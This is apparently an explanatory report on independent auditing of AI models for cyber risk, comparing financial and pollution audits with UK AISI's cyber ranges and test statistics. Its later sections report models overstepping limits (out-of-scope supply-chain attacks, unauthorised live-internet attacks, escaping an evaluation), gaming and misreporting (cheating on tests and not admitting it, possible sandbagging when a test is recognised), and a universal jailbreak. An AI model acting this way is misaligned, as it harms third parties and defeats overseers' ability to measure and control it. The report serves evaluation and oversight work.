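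The best-known audit failure involved Enron, a Texan energy company that used off-the-books partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had nearly ceased to exist.

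Andersen's valuable reputation did not protect Enron's investors, although defenders of the usual arrangement argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. One reason may be that the reputation belonged to the whole firm, while the partners in charge of Enron's audit depended on Enron.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made several changes:

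- Auditors may no longer sell many kinds of consulting, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial systems, to the companies they audit.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years.
- A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, hires the auditor and sets its fee.
- A non-profit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), decides which firms may audit listed companies. It also inspects their work and fines them for violations.

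A company still picks and pays its audit firm, and can keep the same firm for decades. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea.

The limits on consulting would affect AI immediately. Under rules like those for financial auditors, Accenture might well have to choose between evaluating Anthropic's models and promoting its tools.

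### What inspectors find in the auditors' work

The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and publishes the results. It records a serious deficiency when it judges that the auditor signed an opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such deficiencies:

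| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most of the audits they review for their risk, so these figures don't show how common bad audits are overall. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, because the auditor may have reached the right answer without doing the required work. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that most deficiencies do not necessarily imply a material misstatement.

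Smaller firms and specialised audits do worse. Inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined in 2024, and in about half of those at eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The rate for audits of brokerage firms was 66% in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Auditors have these problems despite settled standards, licensing and more than twenty years of public inspection. Early AI evaluations are unlikely to be better supported by evidence, and it would take inspections to find out whether they are.

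The Big Four's sudden improvement in 2025 has also raised doubts about the inspectors. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that if earlier trends had continued, the combined rate would have been 14% or 17%, not 8%. It puts the odds that the fall from 2024 was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. In the meantime, the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members.

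The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB to strike findings from the draft reports, but its evidence is circumstantial. All four reports on the 2024 inspections have the same date, while the dates of the 2025 reports span nine weeks. The PCAOB also gave no explanation for the latest improvement, though a year earlier it had published a staff report explaining a smaller one. The author admits that this is speculation built on speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

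Enforcement has also weakened. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). But inspectors had not stopped looking, and still faulted a third of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton. Investors can't tell whether auditors improved, inspectors became more lenient, or both, which puts them in much the same position as someone reading a developer's favourable report on its own model.

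Some of the secrecy in audit oversight is deliberate. The PCAOB's report on KPMG (2026) says that the board cannot publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems, but if they do, the public doesn't learn what was wrong.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

To measure how far the usual arrangement distorts reports, a researcher must compare what the auditor wrote with what was true. Duflo and colleagues did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

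Plants nevertheless paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the researchers' estimate of what the measurements cost to take, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
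- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings were most accurate received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

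The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the difference. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

Plants under the new rules then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* expresses as a 28% cut. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. When the researchers capped extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

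The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above the limit.

The regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Plants still pay for their audits, but they no longer choose the auditor. Software assigns one, and J-PAL reports that the cost is fixed.

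For AI evaluation, the experiment is good evidence that incentives can change what the same people report. It also suggests that licensing and rotation, two of the remedies in Sarbanes-Oxley, can fail if the client still chooses the auditor and nobody repeats the work. It can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

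Other features of Gujarat don't carry over to AI. A smokestack has a legal limit and a standard way of measuring emissions, so a large gap between two readings a few days apart is good evidence of misreporting. If a second team gets a higher hacking score from a model, the first team may have had worse tools. A bonus for agreement could then reward both teams for running the same weak test. Gujarat also had between 34 and 42 audit firms working in the experiment, so the researchers had a pool to draw from. Finally, the plants cleaned up because a regulator was willing to cut off their electricity, and honest reports about an AI model would change less if nobody acted on them.

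### Where the likeness ends

AI auditing lacks a settled standard partly because it is new. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing how AI systems fit together with other systems, found that more than 66% of the audits it examined were only concepts or proposals. Most had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. Practice may catch up, but a model that passes every test required by a cyber evaluation standard may still be dangerous. In financial audit, by contrast, a standard can settle what counts as revenue, because profit is partly a convention.

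Financial accounts also describe a year that has ended, whereas a finding about what an AI model can do may be out of date within months. A developer may update the model within weeks of an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings should lapse when the conditions behind them change, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change should count. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous, because people build better tools for it.

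The most awkward difference is that nobody knows the upper limit of a model's hacking ability. A bank can confirm an exact account balance, but a hacking test can establish only the minimum a model can do. Financial auditors face a similar problem when they look for debts that a company has left out of its accounts. They can't sample from a list of missing items, so they look for traces elsewhere, such as payments the company makes after the end of the year. The equivalent traces of a model's ability are real attacks after release, so evaluators would find them late.

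A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a ledger stays the same when an auditor opens it. Auditors have experience of people who do this. Managers can tidy up before a visit, and Gujarat's plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their pollution controls just for the day. Surprise visits help, as does checking figures with an outside party such as a bank. Someone evaluating a model has no outside party to confirm the result, and would have to make the test itself indistinguishable from ordinary use.

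Financial audit also differs in who suffers from a wrong opinion. In principle the auditor works for the investors, who own the company and can sue it, vote against it or sell their shares. A hospital attacked with the help of a model may have no relationship with the developer or the evaluator. Pollution is a closer comparison than finance, since the people downstream of a factory don't hire its auditor either. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and business customers will demand audits, but insurers will press for safety only if they expect to pay for the damage.

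Finally, the small size of the market makes independence harder. Other professions often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An evaluator that worked only for AI developers and earned the same from each would need seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There may be only five to fifteen such developers. Evaluators could take other kinds of work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, or regulators could allow a higher limit. Many of the experts also own shares in the companies they would examine.

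Brundage and colleagues reply that the obstacles to AI auditing are "substantial but not unprecedented". Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories under strict terms. Other industries built their oversight in stages. US law required safety approval for new medicines only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937, and proof that they worked only after the thalidomide disaster. Aviation leaders pushed for federal rules in 1926 because they thought flying could not succeed commercially without them, and the government tightened the rules after later crashes.

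This history is a good argument against waiting for complete standards and a full supply of auditors before starting. It helps less with unknown upper limits or with models that recognise tests, because experience alone may not remove those problems. Brundage and colleagues accept that other industries do not solve AI's distinctive difficulties. They also point out that food safety rests on more than a century of research, while AI would need a comparable investment in far less time. The precedents are also uncomfortable because so many of the improvements followed deaths.

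### Penetration testing and product inspection

Penetration testers are specialists whom organisations hire to break into their own systems. They look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones into a working attack, so their work is the closest match for testing a model's safeguards and hacking ability. However, the client usually receives the report and decides who else may read it. Product inspection relies more on fixed tests. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, certifies products against published standards, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. In the EU, manufacturers may declare many products safe themselves, but they must keep the technical evidence and accept legal responsibility. An accredited outside body examines the design of high-risk products. Authorities can also spot-check goods on sale and order recalls.

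Product inspection is therefore a sensible pattern for standard tests that evaluators repeat on every new version of a model, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that the model is harmless. Financial audit is a good pattern for checking the developer's claims and records, to establish whether it ran the tests it reported, followed its own thresholds and told its board about bad results. Gujarat's pollution audits are a better guide than financial audits to choosing and paying evaluators.

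## How an outside evaluator tests a model for cyber risk

Unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, an evaluator of a model's hacking ability has no standard measurement to take. The evaluator must decide which attacks matter and then build something for the model to attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several sets of results from one such target, a simulated company network named The Last Ones, so outsiders can follow that evaluation from design to results.

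### Choosing the threat and the tasks

An evaluator begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they already have. The evaluator needs one test for criminals who ask a model to fix a few lines of code and another for criminals who give it a network connection and leave it to work overnight. For its test The Last Ones, AISI assumed that the attacker already had access to a small company's network and would leave the rest to the model. The results therefore don't measure how easily a model could get in from outside.

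Public institutes have begun to agree on how to make such choices. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks that before running any tests, evaluators decide why they are testing, define exactly what ability they want to measure and justify their tasks. The Network brings together institutes from nine countries and the EU. It completed the guidance around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

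The guidance covers tests that a computer can grade and that the evaluator adopts from others. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human, and the interpretation of results, all of which matter for cyber risk. It also leaves out agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. The Network's members plan to give agents particular attention next.

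Institutes also run tests together. AISI lists a July 2025 international exercise on AI agents, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 the two institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. If two teams get different scores on the same task, they learn how much a result depends on who runs the test.

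AISI's simplest cyber tasks are single capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text. AISI has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them on average and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on its expert tasks, and the 4.4-point difference between that model's two scores is larger than the 2.8-point difference between the two models.

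These exercises test one skill at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI first adapted public challenges, then started building its own networks because the challenges were too simple, were unrealistic and poorly represented defenders who monitor their systems. A model may also have seen the answers to public challenges in training.

Evaluators can also have a model look for unknown flaws in real products. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, does this in its FrontierCyber suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%, and neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, Elite. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are not a reliable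 guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

A cyber range joins many tasks into a single attack. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of computers, services and weaknesses, which experts arrange so that each step of the attack leads to the next. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes a second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

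### Drawing out the model's ability

The evaluator then gives the model tools, a scaffold and a token budget. The scaffold is software that passes the model's commands to the network and returns the results. Tokens are the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes, and the budget limits how many it can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. A report that a model "cannot" complete an attack therefore means little unless it also states the token budget.

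Evaluators usually have to try several prompts and settings. If they try 50 versions and report the best score, some of that score will be luck. The Network's guidance therefore suggests setting aside a handful of tasks for first experiments, using 70–80% for tuning and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final result. Evaluators can't divide a range this way because its steps all belong to one attack. They would have to tune on one range and report results from another, and in May 2026 AISI had only two.

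The guidance also recommends comparing early scores with the developer's. A large gap may mean that the evaluator has a damaged or badly configured copy of the model. This comparison is awkward for an outside evaluator, which is supposed to be checking the developer's figures. But if its scores are far below the developer's, the gap needs to be explained before anyone treats them as evidence of low risk.

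AISI measures capability with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off. To judge the safeguards, the evaluator must also run the model with them on and put as much effort into defeating them as it put into the attack itself. If a model completes an attack in every run without safeguards and refuses in every run with them, the evaluator has learned only that the safeguards stop someone who asks directly. Determined attackers will try other approaches, and in February 2026 AISI published an automated method for getting past even the best-defended systems.

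### What ten runs can show

In April 2026, Mythos Preview took over all of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, which never finished. Counting completed steps lets an evaluator compare models even when none of them finishes.

A month later, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished in six of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that this checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

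Six is twice three, but ten runs are too few to show that the model had become twice as good. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For three successes in ten, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 7%. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 65%. The same calculation for AISI's other range results, including those from a harder range named Zero Energy, gives these figures:

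| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
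| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and the newer version did so in six of ten. Any success rate between 26% and 65% is consistent with both results. This overlap doesn't prove that the two versions are equally good, so it is better to compare them directly. If they were equally good and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

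Small samples are most dangerous when the model fails. If a model succeeds at an attack 30% of the time, an evaluator with time for only three runs has about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of seeing three failures and reporting that the model could not do the attack. Even ten failures out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of 31%.

Results also depend on how the evaluator scores repeated runs. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and an evaluator could truthfully report either figure. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 of its smaller tasks "at least once", a more generous measure than the average success rates it gives elsewhere. The average measures how reliably a model succeeds, but the "at least once" score is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying without anyone noticing.

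### Reading the transcripts

A model can submit a correct flag without having done the exercise, so AISI examines transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and which commands it ran. In July 2026 it published a count of how often five models had cheated in its cyber tests, either by breaking a rule or by taking a shortcut the task did not allow. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

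Some models looked for answers online, and some attacked systems unrelated to the task. AISI regards the rates as minimums, because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases. The rates count attempts, so they don't measure how much cheating raised the scores. An evaluator also has to decide how to treat successful cheating, because a model that breaks into the scoring software hasn't done the exercise but has demonstrated a hacking skill that belongs in the report.

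Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and that some wrote almost no reasoning for the step in question. AISI now combines an AI monitor with human reviewers. The Network also advises evaluators to check any such monitor against human judgements on a sample of transcripts.

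Transcripts also show why a model failed. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill at attacking industrial equipment. In another case, AISI had set up a task wrongly and no model could have solved it, but the score alone would have made the failure look like a lack of ability.

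### Comparing the model with a person

AISI also expresses its results as human working time. It estimates how long each individual exercise would take an expert, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which would mean almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase. Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend.

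These figures rest on limited data about human performance. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those under timed conditions. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit on tokens. Such a suite is saturated, meaning the best models score too highly for evaluators to tell them apart. For runs without the limit, AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

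The 20 hours for The Last Ones is also an estimate. It gives a sense of scale, but a model that finishes the range can't necessarily replace a person for 20 hours of other hacking work. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

### A harder range

To address saturation, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps. The test simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

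On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had taken administrative control of the simulated research network. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

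A success rate near 100% takes far fewer runs to establish than one near 30%, so this result is statistically much more reliable than those on The Last Ones. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.

The conditions still favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI had disabled their safeguards.
- Automated protection was running on the computers, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond.
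- AISI had turned off one of Windows' own protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates.
- A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start, though they still had no passwords.

AISI wanted to test whether a model could break into the network and then take it over. Because of the configuration mistake, the test instead measured what a model could do once it was already partly inside, as The Last Ones does. For the next version, AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately and to isolate the parts of the network from one another more strictly.

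Zero Energy also became saturated almost immediately. It was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, but too easy for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The two Astra models now differ on it only in time and cost.

### From a score to an estimate of risk

A successful attack in a test shows only the minimum that the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that it isn't clear how far an ability shown in one setting will carry over to another. An estimate of risk also depends on the attackers and on their targets' defences.

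AISI has so far learned least from its ranges about whether anyone would stop an attacker. The Last Ones has no defenders, and a model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. A hypothetical attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt and unlimited attempts will almost certainly get in eventually. If there is a 50% chance after each failed attempt that defenders notice and shut him out permanently, his overall chance of success falls to 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. The real figure could be lower, because defenders might also interrupt an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. A model that learned to avoid notice would raise it.

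Real networks can be harder or easier to attack than ranges. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Most companies rely on cloud services, which AISI did not test here. But forgotten machines make an attacker's work easier, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks.

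Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He based this judgement on what the NCSC knows about those networks, and AISI did not measure it.

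AISI had found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by a few months on cyber tasks. Haigh put the gap at four to six months, and therefore expected open models to reach abilities like Astra's during 2027. A developer's classifiers would then give little protection, because the person running an open model controls the software around it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a high score as a forecast of disaster. It doesn't show that the scores were wrong, because safeguards, good defences or a lack of capable criminals could each explain why no catastrophe followed.

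The scores could understate the risk for two further reasons. First, AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, and a criminal who can steer a model when it gets stuck may do better than the model alone. Second, a model may recognise a test and could then do badly on purpose. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. In its guidance, the Network tells evaluators to report any signs that a model suspects it is being tested, but acknowledges that a model may suspect this without writing it.

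### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra carries out attacks that are possible but out of bounds. The model had a security task in a simulated environment where it could also reach simulated outsiders. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on and that was not part of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

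AISI tested Astra before its release and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figure does not describe the public version. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. A clear "no" might have produced a lower figure. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

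AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation, which could distort the result in either direction. A model might attack more freely because it believes no real people will suffer, or behave better because it believes someone is watching.

OpenAI's system card for Astra, by contrast, describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The two findings may both be correct, because OpenAI's figure comes from a wide range of ordinary work, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for a particular failure. A model can improve on average and still get worse in the situations where a failure would do the most damage. An evaluator that had only repeated OpenAI's tests would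 probably have missed this.

AISI acknowledges that its scenarios based on past incidents can show whether a new model repeats an old failure, but not whether it fails in new ways.

### When the test does the damage

One of the incidents that AISI drew on was its own. On 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI identified 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. After an alert, AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It then spent days reviewing the transcripts.

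AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools and work more like human attackers, so no model had escaped. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers. The instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. According to OpenAI's account, AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.

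AISI was responsible for the connection and the instructions, but these don't fully explain the unauthorised actions, which occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). If the two models had been equally prone to such behaviour, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was therefore probably more likely to overstep than GPT-5.6 Sol.

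Responsibility was different in the other cases that summer. In July, AI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran itself and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its evaluations. Someone had misconfigured an outside company's testing environment and left it connected to the internet. When a developer chooses to run its model in an environment that another company supplies, both companies need to check its connections. In August, CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* reported that a private security tester had also found models exploiting real systems.

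A financial auditor who makes a mistake may mislead investors, but opening the ledger does not harm a stranger. A cyber evaluator can harm one simply by running the test. Several duties follow from the incidents of 2026:

- Evaluators should keep tests off the internet unless the question requires a connection, and have someone outside the team check the set-up before the first run. AISI's own review missed the configuration mistake in Zero Energy.
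- They should state exactly what the model may do with any connection it has, without relying on the instructions to contain it.
- They should watch runs as they happen and be able to stop them. After the July incident AISI began building controls on internet access and real-time monitoring that should block a harmful agent, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).
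- They should secure their own computers against the models. In the cheating study, one model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside, and AISI said that the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security.
- When something goes wrong, they should stop related tests, warn the people affected and publish what happened. AISI published its report a week after its incident.

Some of these duties make the tests less realistic. A model without internet access can't fetch the tools a human attacker would use, so it may score lower than it would in a real attack. AISI accepted this limitation with Zero Energy, which it ran offline with separate monitoring, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The Astra models still solved it. For weaker models, an evaluator could restore some realism by supplying a fixed set of tools inside the closed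 network.

Closed networks can also fail, as OpenAI's did, and one that contained an earlier model may not contain its successor. AISI has published tests of whether agents can break out of their closed environments. It has also used advanced models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. An evaluator could run both checks with each new model before giving it any targets to attack.

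## What evaluators are allowed to see and to publish

To measure the Astra models' full hacking ability on Zero Energy, AISI needed versions without safeguards, which ordinary customers can't get. The developer usually decides whether an evaluator gets such a version, what else it may examine and how much it may publish. A well-designed evaluation can therefore leave the main question unanswered if the evaluator isn't given the evidence needed to answer it.

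### From the public product to the company's records

More access lets an evaluator answer harder questions about cyber risk, but it also gives a thief more to take.

| What the evaluator gets | Cyber question it helps to answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Could a criminal with an ordinary account get help with an attack? | Little, apart from any way round the safeguards that the evaluator finds |
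| A version before release | How dangerous is the model, while the developer can still change it? | The abilities of an unreleased product |
| A version without safeguards | What is the most that the model can do? | A working hacking tool |
| The model's internals | Could someone retrain the model to restore abilities that safety training had suppressed? | The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to run it |
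| Records and staff | Did the company run the tests it reported, and who can use the unprotected model? | Trade secrets, customers' data and security flaws that the company hasn't repaired |

Evaluators who test a model only after its release can see what criminals could do with it, but by then criminals can use it too. Early access avoids this problem only if evaluators can also test the version that the developer finally releases. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards in general and not just for one request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's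 word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had argued that outside assessments help to validate the company's safety claims, but in this case AISI did not validate the fix.

Someone who steals an evaluator's password could use a version of the model without safeguards to attack others. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft, tampering and data leaks. An evaluator's mistake can also affect several developers at once. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular said that its customers' disclosures about models reaching real systems in 2026 all came from the same fault in one test scenario. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs that summer and found three such cases.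 The SC Media commentary argues that a customer should be able to ask, months later, whether its own runs used a faulty set-up. Developers would then also need some access to the evaluator's records.

Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. An evaluator with what Tlaie and Farrell call black-box access can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words or the activity of its artificial neurons. White-box access covers all of the model's internals. "De facto" white-box access lets the evaluator run any analysis on the model without copying its weights. This is an attractive compromise for cyber risk, because anyone who stole a copy of the weights would permanently have the model's hacking skill.

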